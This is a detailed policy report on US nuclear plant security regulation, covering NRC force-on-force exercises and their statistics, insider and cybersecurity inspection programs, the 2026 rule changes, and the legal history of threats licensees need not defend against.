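The calculation covers only one route, but attackers can choose another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course, therefore rates a site by its weakest path. Byrum and colleagues likewise warn against averaging the results of different attack scenarios. A site that scores 0.9 on one route and 0.3 on another should be rated 0.3 against attackers who have studied it. Software can help search for the weakest route, but it can't find an underground passage that nobody entered into the model.

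Attackers can also target the defence itself. They might attack the guards first, draw them away with a diversion, or disable the alarms and communications, possibly by hacking them. Detection, communication and the guards' arrival could then all become less reliable at once, whereas a simple calculation treats each as fixed and independent of the others.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid by definition, because neutralization means the chance that the guards win once they have arrived. The result can be wrong when analysts estimate each probability with a separate model, because how the guards arrive affects whether they win, and a crude combat model may miss that. The 2007 course described this shortcut as "now-discredited" and used it only because proper simulations were impractical in a classroom.

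Byrum and colleagues recommend simulating the whole attack instead, running each scenario several hundred times and letting detection succeed or fail as the attack unfolds. They expect results below 1.0 and warn that this may disconcert security professionals who are used to winning every mock attack. Morale and tactical decisions are hard to simulate. The result also depends on uncertain inputs, so analysts should give a range rather than a single figure like 0.54, which looks more precise than it is.

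### Insiders

Fences and alarms do little against an insider, who works at the site and may know its weak points, have a badge that opens the doors, and have the authority to tell others to look away. If an insider at the invented site halved the chance of detection, effectiveness would drop from 0.54 to 0.27.

In the 2007 course, analysts account for outsiders with inside help by adjusting the detection, delay and response figures and running the analysis again. For insiders acting alone, they work through possible strategies on worksheets. Byrum and colleagues still describe insider threats as hard to analyse, and want every site to assess them, whether or not it has an insider program.

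The insider program is meant to keep dangerous people out and limit what any one person can do. Under the access authorisation rule, 10 CFR 73.56, a licensee must check a person's identity, work history, credit and criminal record, and arrange a psychological assessment, before letting them enter the protected area without an escort. Fitness-for-duty rules add drug and alcohol testing and measures to limit fatigue.

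Vetting covers a person's history only up to the day of the check, so licensees also run behavioural observation programs. Staff learn to notice worrying changes in colleagues and must report them. These programs can catch someone who becomes angry, indebted or unstable after years of good work. They are less likely to catch a calm, patient recruit, and they rely on people being willing to report a friend.

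A two-person rule guards against an insider whom vetting and observation have both missed. It requires two qualified people to be present for a sensitive task, each able to see what the other is doing and to recognise a wrong move. One insider then can't act unnoticed, although two working together could.

In 2025, the NRC completed 12 access authorisation inspections at power plants, which produced two findings, and 12 fitness-for-duty inspections, which produced one. These results suggest that licensees mostly follow the procedures, but they don't measure how many untrustworthy people the procedures missed. This gap matters because the commissioners counted on such programs when they set the insider threat in 2003.

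The details may soon change. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released with the proposed security rule in June, include new versions of the guides on insider mitigation, access authorisation and fitness for duty. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would allow remote fitness assessments and more kinds of drug-testing technology. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, gave 23 November as the publication date for the final rule, but the agency has since extended the comment period.

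### Computer security

The cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. It covers digital systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, along with supporting systems whose failure would harm those functions. This includes reactor shutdown controls, alarm and badge systems, and emergency communications. The rule generally doesn't cover an office computer unless someone could use it to interfere with one of these systems. The industry calls the covered equipment "critical digital assets".

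Plants isolate these assets from outside networks, including the internet. The most important systems usually sit in the innermost of several network layers, behind hardware that lets data flow out but not in. Engineers elsewhere can then read a temperature but can't send a command. Isolation leaves other ways in, such as a maintenance laptop, a memory stick or a part that someone tampered with before delivery, so licensees need controls on those too.

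There are 147 such controls, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). They appear in the NRC's guide and in a template from the trade association NEI that the NRC has endorsed. Analysts of physical security start with a described attacker, but the public DBT doesn't describe the hacker, so in practice the cyber program is largely a list of controls.

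Inspectors also find the most problems in cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, from 26 inspections. The next largest source, inspections of protective strategy, produced six. The NRC rated 59 of the 61 findings as having very low security significance, and it expects cyber findings to decline as licensees' programs mature.

Security findings overall, including those at fuel facilities, fell by 48 percent from 2024. Some of the drop may reflect real improvement, but it is weak evidence of better security because the NRC also carried out fewer inspections, partly because of a lapse in government funding. In June 2025 it also told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items.

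The inspector general's audit, published on 4 June 2026, called the cyber inspection program "fundamentally robust and adaptive". The auditors used "robust" to mean that the NRC had qualified inspectors, sound processes and enough resources. They assessed how well the agency inspects, not whether a plant could withstand a skilled hacker.

The auditors' main criticism was that the guidance was unclear. Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies involving 73 of the controls. Some licensees told the auditors that many findings arose because the guidance was vague and inspectors interpreted it differently. Licensees have an interest in blaming the guidance, but the auditors also watched an inspection and saw the two sides disagree about how to evaluate particular controls. The documents list the controls without explaining how fully a plant must implement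 each one. A fuller description of the hacker might help, because inspectors and licensees could then judge a control by whether it would stop that person.

The auditors also found weaknesses in training and planning:

- The NRC had 24 qualified cyber inspectors with about three years' experience on average, and eight of them had less than one year. It did not require regular refresher courses, and had never asked its contractor for the quarterly training sessions in the contract.
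- Inspectors are supposed to send their first request for documents 120 days before a visit. They sent 64 percent of the 109 requests that the auditors examined later than that, and a few licensees had as little as eight days to reply.
- Nine of the 11 licensees that answered a survey said the first request asked for unnecessary or redundant information.
- Some inspectors charged their hours to the wrong budget codes, which could lead the NRC to underestimate what cyber oversight costs.

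The audit made nine recommendations, including clearer guidance on the controls and regular refresher training. NRC staff had no formal comments. The agency is cutting back its cyber inspections. From 2026, each plant gets one every three years instead of every two, which reduces the annual number from 27 to 19. Each inspection team also has one contractor instead of two. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that longer gaps between inspections could erode the inspectors' knowledge but might also leave more time for training.

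On 23 June, the NRC released a draft revision of its cybersecurity guide for power reactors, but only one of the 55 operating plants had based its plan on that guide. The other 54 had used the industry's template.

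## How mock attacks test a site

A calculated effectiveness such as 0.54 depends on estimates of how quickly guards react and how well they fight. A force-on-force exercise checks those estimates by having a trained team try to reach the site's targets while the guards try to stop it. The NRC has run such exercises at power plants since 1982. According to NRC staff, they still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't find by reading a plant's security plans. After some exercises, for example, inspectors told licensees how their guards could move and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other.

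### An inspection in 2025

As of 2025, the NRC tested each power plant and Category I fuel facility every three years, normally with two exercises per inspection. The inspectors spent two weeks on site, with a two-week gap between the first and second.

The inspectors used the first week for planning. They toured the site, noted the number and positions of the guards, and held table-top drills, in which they played through a series of attacks on a mock-up of the plant. The drills also covered what the police and emergency officials would do. With help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, the inspectors then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points in the defence. They gave these to the mock adversary force, the team that plays the attackers, which worked out detailed missions for the inspectors to approve.

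The attackers rehearsed during the gap. The licensee also saw the missions then, because it had to prepare instructions for the controllers who refereed the exercise. It could object that a scenario was unrealistic, too vague or beyond the DBT.

The two sides fought in the second week, using rifles that fired blanks, laser gear that registered hits, and simulated explosives. The plant's normal guard shift kept protecting the site while a second shift fought the mock attackers. At a power plant, the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a fuel facility, they might also try to steal bomb material. Afterwards, the licensee reviewed its performance, and the inspectors checked that it had recorded any problems for correction.

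The NRC gave each exercise one of four grades:

| Grade | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal, such as a serious refereeing failure, obscured the result | 0 |

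In the simplified reactor with two pumps and one switchboard, losing one pump would make the exercise marginal, and losing the switchboard would make it ineffective. Guards who win by improvising can also get an indeterminate grade if their methods conflict with their training or aren't in the site's strategy, because the NRC wants to know whether the strategy works, and a lucky improvisation is poor evidence of that.

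An ineffective exercise has two consequences under the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), the manual for judging results. The licensee automatically gets a "Green" finding, the mildest kind, which denotes very low significance. Inspectors also review the licensee's corrections and return to run another exercise. Green is an odd colour for a result in which real attackers might have caused a meltdown, so the repeat exercise is probably the part that licensees care about. (This edition of the manual, in effect since January 2026, no longer has a marginal grade.)

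### The record since the 1990s

Plants did much worse in the NRC's first regular program of mock attacks, which ran from 1991 to 2001. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, gives its results up to 1998. The NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them (47 percent) the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long campaigned for tougher plant security. But testimony to Congress, published by CounterPunch as *Nuclear Plants and Terrorism* (2002), gives nearly the same figure, reporting that 46 percent of plants had a weakness in their armed response.

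By Lyman's account, the results embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the program, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. Other staff members supported him, and the dissenters took their concerns to the press. The NRC then reinstated the program but began work on a replacement. The industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again, calling the idea a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

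Lyman thinks the NRC would have adopted that proposal if the attacks of September 11, 2001 had not made it politically impossible. The NRC instead suspended the exercises, reviewed its security rules, and launched a redesigned program in November 2004. The following year, Congress added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires the NRC to evaluate security at the facilities it selects at least once every three years, and to include force-on-force exercises in those evaluations.

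In its 2006 audit, GAO considered it too early to conclude that every plant could defeat the DBT, because some plants had not yet held a redesigned exercise. Later results are much better than those of the 1990s. From 2018 to 2025, the annual number of ineffective exercises was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2.

Lyman nonetheless writes that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. This differs from two failures in 33 exercises mostly because Lyman counts plants and the NRC counts exercises. The 33 exercises of 2025 took place over 18 inspections, so if the two ineffective ones were at different sites, 11 percent of the sites tested had a failure. With the same number of inspections, one ineffective exercise in a year would mean a failure at between 5 and 6 percent of the sites tested. Lyman's figure must therefore refer to the plants tested in a given year, because two failures among all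 55 operating plants would be less than 4 percent. "Each year" is a slight overstatement, since 2020 and 2024 had no ineffective exercises.

Chance can't explain a fall from 47 percent to about 5 or 10 percent, and Lyman agrees that plants have become much better at this. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the NRC changed both the test and the standard plants had to meet.

### What a few exercises can prove

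Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6 percent, but with so few failures, chance has a large effect on that figure. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 20 percent, so the 2025 results are compatible with a fleet that fails anywhere from one mock attack in a hundred to one in five. This range assumes that the exercises are independent, but two exercises at the same plant share the same fences and many of the same guards.

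Adding more years narrows the range. The eight years from 2018 had eight ineffective exercises. Assuming 33 exercises a year, the rate would be 8 in 264, or 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 6 percent. This figure is rough because the pandemic disrupted the schedule and the yearly totals must have varied.

Much less is certain about any single plant. Suppose that a plant would lose to 78 percent of the attacks the NRC might stage. It would still have a 0.22 × 0.22 chance of passing two exercises in a row, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, then, two passes rule out only failure rates above 78 percent. In general, the highest failure rate *p* that *n* straight passes leave open is the solution of:

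(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Passes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Years needed at one exercise every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 2 | 78% | 6 |
| 10 | 26% | 30 |
| 29 | 10% | 87 |

This does not mean that plants that pass are likely to be that bad. The calculation uses only the plant's own results in NRC exercises. Inspectors also know how similar plants have performed, what simulations predict, and how the guards have done in the drills and annual exercises that licensees run themselves. If the fleet fails about 3 to 6 percent of exercises, a plant that would fail 78 percent must be very unusual. But then most of the confidence in a plant comes from this other evidence, and its own two passes add only a little.

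The invented site from the effectiveness calculation is a more plausible example of the same problem. It would stop 54 percent of attacks, which is surely not good enough for a reactor. Yet it would have a 54 percent chance of passing one exercise and a 29 percent chance of passing two. The same arithmetic applies to any site that faces only a few tests, including an AI data center that hires a red team.

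Exercises are better at finding faults than at proving that none exist. A single ineffective exercise can expose a specific gap, such as a door the guards reach too late, and the licensee can then fix it. Inspectors choose scenarios to probe for such gaps, so a pass should be somewhat stronger evidence of security than a pass against a randomly chosen attack, though real attackers would also look for weak points.

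### How realistic the attacks are

The statistics come from mock attacks. Among other differences from a real attack, the licensee knows when a mock attack is coming. In the 1990s, plants had six to ten months' notice, according to the testimony in CounterPunch. GAO found in 2003 that plants had used more guards for the exercises than on a normal day. The 47 percent failure rate may therefore understate how vulnerable the plants were.

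The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) lists safety among the reasons for announcing exercises in advance. CBS News reported the argument that somebody could get shot in a realistic exercise held without notice. That seems reason enough, since the real guards are armed and have orders to stop intruders. But an announced exercise tests people who expect a fight. An alarm operator in the last hour of a dull night shift will probably be slower, and at the invented site, one minute in the guards' response time made the difference between an effectiveness of 0.54 and 0.68.

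The simulated weapons have improved since the 1990s, when GAO complained that exercises used rubber guns, which can't simulate gunfire. Laser gear records who hit whom, but a laser beam stops at a bush or a thin partition that a bullet would go through. Nobody can set off real explosives in a working nuclear plant, so controllers decide what a charge would have done. They also call time-outs, which may give either side a chance to regroup.

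Such compromises can also put the guards at a disadvantage. NRC staff say it is hard to fairly simulate attackers using "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary. An exercise built around one can put guards in a fight that could not realistically happen, and licensees have complained that the results were sometimes impossible to interpret.

The choice of attackers creates a conflict of interest. The testimony in CounterPunch alleged that a utility in the 1990s could use its own managers as mock terrorists, and GAO found that the attackers of that period had no training in terrorist tactics. Today's teams train for the job, but the industry still manages them. NEI administers one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra administer the other. NEI has also asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants. NRC inspectors and the special operations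 advisers supervise both teams, which should make it hard for the attackers to go easy on a plant, but the teams are not fully independent of the industry.

As of 2025, the NRC relied on three safeguards against such conflicts: an attacking team separate from the plant's staff, standard laser gear maintained to a DOE specification, and scenarios that the NRC mostly wrote itself. It used none of them when it only observed an exercise that a licensee ran.

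### What the commissioners decided in April 2026

The commissioners set out a new program in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April. During the current three-year cycle, from 2026 to 2028, the NRC will still run one exercise per inspection. It will separately inspect an exercise that the licensee runs, perhaps with fewer inspectors and more technology. Licensees may help write the scenarios for the NRC's exercise. The results will focus on "learning and correcting any weaknesses". After the cycle, the NRC is to switch to observing a single exercise that the licensee runs.

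Under the memorandum, the NRC will keep running exercises until the cycle is complete, so the first year without them would be 2029. The staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028. Press accounts have been imprecise about the date of the switch. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) put it in 2028, and others wrote "by 2028".

The NRC cut the number of exercises per inspection from three to two in 2014. In May 2024, the commissioners approved a further cut to one, plus closer observation of a licensee's own exercise, effective 1 January 2026. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper of 3 February, instead proposed two NRC-run exercises in one visit and no separate observation, but the commissioners kept the single exercise.

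The staff had a good case. A single exercise may be over quickly, test only one narrow route, and involve few of the guards. Any artificial element in it also has more influence on the result. If bad weather or a failure of the simulation spoils the only exercise, the inspectors have to come back, whereas with two they may still have one to judge. The NRC canceled two exercises in 2025 because of weather and a third because of the lapse in government funding.

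The commissioners did accept the staff's proposal on scenarios. If a licensee chooses the new option, the NRC will give it the target sets, directions of attack and DBT attributes that the exercise should include. The licensee will then write the scenario, the attackers' mission and the controllers' instructions, and submit them for approval. The staff expect most power plants to choose this option.

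They also agreed to end the grades. Under the staff's proposal, an ineffective exercise would no longer count as a finding by itself. The licensee would still have to record and correct any weaknesses, and inspectors would check some of the corrections later. According to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130* (2026), the agency issued a new force-on-force procedure on 5 June, and the revised security inspection program took effect on 1 July.

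### A cap on how many threats a scenario may combine

The staff paper also described two changes that did not need the commissioners' approval. One would give each scenario a score and set a maximum, which would limit how many attributes of the DBT the NRC could use against a plant in one exercise. A scenario that used every attribute at once, from vehicle bombs to inside help, would be much harder to defeat than one that used two or three.

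DOE already uses such a method, the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix, and a working group of the NRC, DOE and the Department of Defense recommended that the NRC adapt it. The staff want scenarios that are difficult but reasonable for a private security force to defend against, and a scheme that favours the attributes that intelligence suggests are most probable. A cap would also make exercises more comparable, since one plant may now face a much harder scenario than another.

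NEI is writing the scheme, and the NRC will evaluate it before using it. NEI planned to submit a draft in February 2026, but the NRC's *Pre-submittal Meeting for NEI Scoring Methodology* (2026), the notice of a closed meeting on 22 April, described the submission as still to come.

The staff concede that the cap could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full DBT. That perception would be correct if the cap excludes some combinations that the DBT allows, because no exercise would test the plant against them. The cap matters more now that each inspection has only one exercise, since two could at least divide the attributes between them. The reference to what a private force can reasonably handle also brings back GAO's concern about the 2003 DBT.

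The NRC will also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate, including entry through unattended openings. Inspectors will look for such weaknesses in other inspections instead. That is sensible if the simulations were as misleading as the staff describe, but an inspector with a checklist may miss weaknesses that a motivated attacker would find.

### The case for the changes and Lyman's objections

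NRC staff argue that the grades had fostered a "win or lose" mindset. Because a loss meant a violation, licensees had a reason to dispute each scenario in advance. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, said that without the grades, both sides would think about what they could gain from the exercise. NEI made much the same argument. It has some merit, since a company that fears a bad grade may prefer an easy exercise, and easy exercises find fewer faults.

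Groom also expects scenarios to become more realistic, because licensees know their plants better than the NRC does. The staff modelled the new arrangement on emergency drills, for which licensees already write scenarios that the NRC reviews. The comparison is weak in one respect because, unlike accidents, attackers look for weak points. Much of a mock attack's value depends on how cleverly the attackers choose their approach, and the licensee, which knows the plant's weaknesses best, also has the most reason to keep them out of the exercise. The NRC's control over targets and directions of attack should limit this problem, but may not remove it.

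The other reason is the inspector time required. The old procedure budgeted a nominal 393 inspector-hours per force-on-force inspection. The staff estimated that their own version would take 144 to 208 hours with two exercises, and about 32 fewer with one. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the whole security inspection program will use about half its former resources.

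The NRC could accept all of these arguments and still run exercises. Lyman points out that the staff never offered the commissioners the option to stop running them, and the staff paper confirms this. The idea came from NEI, which in July 2025 recommended eliminating NRC-led exercises at operating plants. The memorandum cites only stakeholder feedback and the president's executive order as reasons for the approved revisions.

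In the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman called the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. That goes too far as a prediction, because the NRC has not yet written the plan for them and could keep control of the targets or require outside attackers. But the memorandum already describes an expected move away from NRC-provided laser gear and mock adversary forces. Combined with licensee-written scenarios, that change would weaken all three safeguards against conflicts of interest. The proposal is also close to one that Orrik criticized before September 11.

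Dropping formal outcomes would also reduce what outsiders can learn, a drawback that has received less attention. The staff noted that the NRC would have to change the format of its annual report to Congress. It would no longer publish the counts of effective and ineffective exercises, which outsiders can use to at least estimate a failure rate. The memorandum tells the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to detect without grades, and nearly impossible from outside the agency.

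### Whether section 170D allows the change

Lyman calls the switch to licensee-run exercises "legally dubious" and says the conflicts of interest violate the mandate from Congress. The wording of the law gives him some support. Under section 170D, *Security evaluations* in the U.S. Code, "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations", which "shall include force-on-force exercises". The natural reading is that the NRC itself must conduct the exercises. The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

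The NRC can answer that the law requires it to conduct the evaluation but doesn't specify who must organise the exercise. On that reading, the NRC might meet the requirement by having inspectors watch a licensee's exercise and judge the guards' ability to defeat the DBT. The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest applies "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate", which gives the commissioners considerable discretion. The exercises must simulate the DBT only "to the maximum extent practicable", a phrase the staff also use to defend the scoring cap.

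According to the staff paper, the NRC's general counsel had no legal objection to the staff's proposal, under which the NRC would have continued to run two exercises per inspection. The counsel's review therefore did not cover the change that Lyman disputes. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both the statute and the decision but does not say whether they are compatible.

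The transition plan will largely determine whether the NRC can claim to be conducting an evaluation. The agency could plausibly make that claim if it still chooses the targets, approves the attackers and reaches its own judgement of the guards. The claim would be much harder to defend if the NRC watches an exercise that the licensee has designed, staffed and refereed, and then does not judge who won.

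## Attackers a nuclear licensee need not defeat

The mock attackers in an NRC exercise may use only the capabilities the DBT allows, which are far weaker than an army's. Since 1967, reactor licensees have not had to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The NRC also limits the DBT to attackers that a private guard force could reasonably stop, and the government is mainly responsible for stopping stronger ones.

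### The enemy of the state rule

The 1967 exemption is the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13). Under it, an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide "design features or other measures" for the specific purpose of protecting against "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage" by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The same exemption covers the "use or deployment of weapons incident to U.S. defense activities".

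The words "or other person" extend the exemption beyond governments, but the sentence doesn't define "enemy". The exemption covers only measures meant specifically to protect against enemy attack. A reactor needs a massive containment structure in case of accidents, and that structure may well help against a bomb, but the owner doesn't have to make it stronger for that purpose.

In July 2026, Section 50.13 was still in the NRC's rules for reactor licences, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. Another NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts* (10 CFR 52.10), repeats the exemption for a newer licensing route that includes early site permits and standard reactor designs.

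### Turkey Point and Cuba

The rule grew out of Cold War worries about Cuba. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to consider a bombing attack from Cuba. He worried less about an attack in 1967 than about one between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, recounted this history in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

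The AEC had never required applicants to plan for enemy attack, and it proposed making that practice a rule while Siegel's request was pending. It approved the notice of the proposed rule on 9 February 1967, the day before a hearing board discussed whether to let him take part. The board admitted him but, on the AEC's instructions, did not let him question witnesses about enemy attack.

The AEC argued that a civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack, let alone design a reactor to withstand "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons". Defending the country was the military's job, and the nation as a whole shared the risk, as it did for other vital industries. Much of the relevant information was also secret, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings.

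The court upheld both the construction permits and the rule in August 1968. The Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to consider "the common defense and security" and the public's health and safety. The judges read these phrases narrowly, excluding threats such as a bombing raid. They concluded that Congress had used the first to mean such things as keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands, and the second to mean protection from accidents. An applicant had to prove that a plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to use against it in 1984.

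The decision allowed the AEC to ignore enemy attack but did not require it to. The decision also carries less authority now. A different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, wrote in a footnote to its 2009 ruling on the DBT, *Public Citizen v. NRC*, that such broad discretion "would not apply today". Since the earlier decision, the NRC has adopted DBTs of its own, and Congress has told it what to consider when revising them.

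### What private guards can reasonably stop

When the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the DBT in 1994, nuclear companies argued that the enemy rule (50.13) freed them from installing vehicle barriers. The NRC disagreed because building a vehicle barrier is practical for a company, unlike defending against missiles.

By 2007, practicality had become the main test. In that year's notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the DBT as the largest adversary against which it believed private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". The law reserves the most powerful weapons for the military and police, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to describe an attacker whom licensees could defeat only with weapons they can't have. But Congress had recently let the NRC authorise better weapons for guards, and the notice allows for a stronger DBT attacker if the guards' capabilities improve.

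Commenters found this vague. Several wanted a clear boundary between the licensee's responsibilities and the government's, but the NRC called such a boundary "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred to have licensees and agencies plan together. Others argued that the government should take over plant security if private guards can't cope. The NRC replied that it had no authority to federalise the guards or demand troops. It also feared confusion over command, since two classes of employees would then share responsibility for reactor safety during an attack.

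Because of the private-force limit, the DBT depends on what guards can do as well as what attackers can do. If terrorists acquire a weapon that guards can't legally counter, the danger grows, but the requirement may not. The NRC still expects guards to resist attackers stronger than the DBT, with what it calls a "graded reduction in effectiveness". It is reasonable to expect this of guards, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection.

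### Why the 2007 rule left out aircraft

Aircraft were the hardest case, because the rule was a response to attacks with airliners. The danger was also much older than 2001. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* recounts how, in November 1972, three hijackers made a pilot circle the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash the airliner into it. The plant suspended operations.

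About 820 of the comments on the 2007 rule included a request for the NRC to consider "beamhenges" or similar barriers. A beamhenge is a shield of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a plant's important buildings to stop an aircraft before it reached them. The Committee to Bridge the Gap had asked for them in its 2004 petition.

The NRC decided that stopping an aircraft requires military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. A company would need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and to get permission to fire, and the shot might harm people nearby. The NRC therefore left stopping aircraft to other federal agencies and told licensees to limit the damage from a crash. Since 2002 it had required plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion, including by planning how to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool.

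The NRC also cited detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. It considered the existing measures sufficient and rejected the beamhenges.

### The challenge in the Ninth Circuit

The advocacy group Public Citizen and a Californian group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, took the NRC to court, as did the state of New York. By Public Citizen's account, an earlier lawsuit by the two groups had led to the rulemaking. Public Citizen argued in its brief that the NRC had not adequately explained how it decides what private guards can handle, and that the limit unlawfully let costs reduce the public's protection.

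The challengers lost in July 2009. The Ninth Circuit could overturn the rule only if the NRC had acted arbitrarily or contrary to law, and the majority found that it had done neither. The majority thought the NRC had been applying a private-force test for years without stating it precisely, and saw no evidence that the test was based on cost. A cap on the number of guards, for example, might reflect the practical difficulty of keeping a private "standing army" at a plant.

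The majority compared an airliner to a missile. Guards can fight attackers who arrive by truck, but no attackers survive a plane crash. The law requires "adequate protection", which leaves room for some risk, and the NRC could count other agencies' work toward that protection. The judges, borrowing from a 2004 Second Circuit decision, held that relying on those agencies was "not equivalent to ignoring the risk".

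The challengers had a good precedent in the vehicle barriers the NRC required in 1994, which are passive defences like beamhenges (steel-beam shields against aircraft). The majority answered that those barriers were an extra precaution above the legal minimum, so the NRC didn't have to treat aircraft the same way.

Judge Sidney Thomas accepted the private-force limit but dissented on aircraft. The NRC's reassuring studies were secret, and it had not offered the judges even redacted versions. The other studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, found that some nuclear facilities might not withstand an airliner. According to one, even a light aircraft could cause a meltdown. The NRC had neither mentioned nor rebutted these studies. Thomas also asked why the NRC considered barriers critical against truck bombs but not worth considering against aircraft.

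Thomas had the better argument about barriers. The majority explained why guards can't fight an aircraft, but a barrier requires no fighting, and a company can build one without military weapons. This doesn't settle whether beamhenges would work. The NRC itself accepted that owners could do more when it announced in February 2009 that applicants for new reactors would have to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the effects of an airliner's impact. It described this as a margin beyond what adequate protection requires.

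### Who covers the rest

The 2007 notice and the court rulings give a rough division of labour:

| Threat | Who is responsible for stopping it | What the licensee still does |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | Airport and airline security, aviation regulators, military air defence | Limits fire damage and keeps the fuel cool |
| Bombing or missile attack by a foreign state | The armed forces | Nothing specific, though the containment structure may help |
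| A ground force stronger than the DBT | Local police, with state and federal help | Keeps fighting and alerts the NRC so that federal help can come |

Intelligence agencies and the FBI may also catch a plot before it reaches the plant.

It is hard to say who is accountable for this remainder as a whole. The NRC must still judge whether the public is adequately protected, but it can't order an air patrol. The agencies that can order one must defend the whole country, and the notice describes no guarantee to any particular plant. However, the Ninth Circuit cited a finding that the aviation regulator and the Department of Defense had protected the airspace over nuclear plants more than once after apparently credible threats to specific sites.

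The NRC also rehearsed the arrangement in March 2006, when it hosted a table-top exercise on an aircraft attack with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the military's Northern Command. The exercise confirmed each agency's responsibilities and clarified how they would communicate. It was useful, but a much weaker test than the mock attacks that licensees face, in which the defenders can visibly lose.

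Guidance from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, more clearly assigns responsibility for the attackers an operator need not defeat. A state should choose a level of attacker capability above which it takes over the main responsibility from the operator, and base its DBTs on attackers below that level. It should also develop measures against the stronger attackers and coordinate its contingency plan with the operator's. Police and armed forces that would have to help should have a say in the DBT. The guidance is not binding, and a state could follow it on paper while keeping too few soldiers near its plants, but it would still have to decide which threats it had taken on.

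The IAEA also separates two steps that the private-force limit tends to combine. Officials should first judge which attackers are capable enough to matter, disregarding the defences a site already has. They should then adjust the description of those attackers for policy reasons, such as cost or the division of duties between state and operator. Someone with access to both versions of the description could see how much of the threat the state had agreed to handle. GAO had asked the NRC to separate the steps in much the same way.

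### Britain's nuclear police

An armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, guards Britain's civil nuclear sites. It had more than 1,800 officers and staff at the end of March 2026, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The officers are servants of the Crown, but the companies that run the sites pay most of the cost. The authority, which governs the force, is accountable to the energy secretary. The UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double* reports that total operating costs rose from £154.1 million in 2024–25 to £178.7 million in 2025–26. The force also took on four non-nuclear energy sites that year.

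The constabulary's mission is to hold attackers off and to retake any nuclear material or important facility they seize, which is a more offensive role than the NRC requires of private guards. The constabulary also provides more than 60 percent of the extra armed officers British police can call on in an emergency, so its officers already work with other forces.

Nuclear sites still need a DBT when a police force protects them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also regulates the constabulary and grades its part in annual exercises, all of which it rated adequate in 2025–26. In its guidance to inspectors, ONR still wants sites to design and test their protection against the state's DBT, and to use threat intelligence to spot newer dangers. The companies remain responsible for security, according to ONR's *Guide for Smaller Dutyholders to the Application of the Security Assessment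 Principles*.

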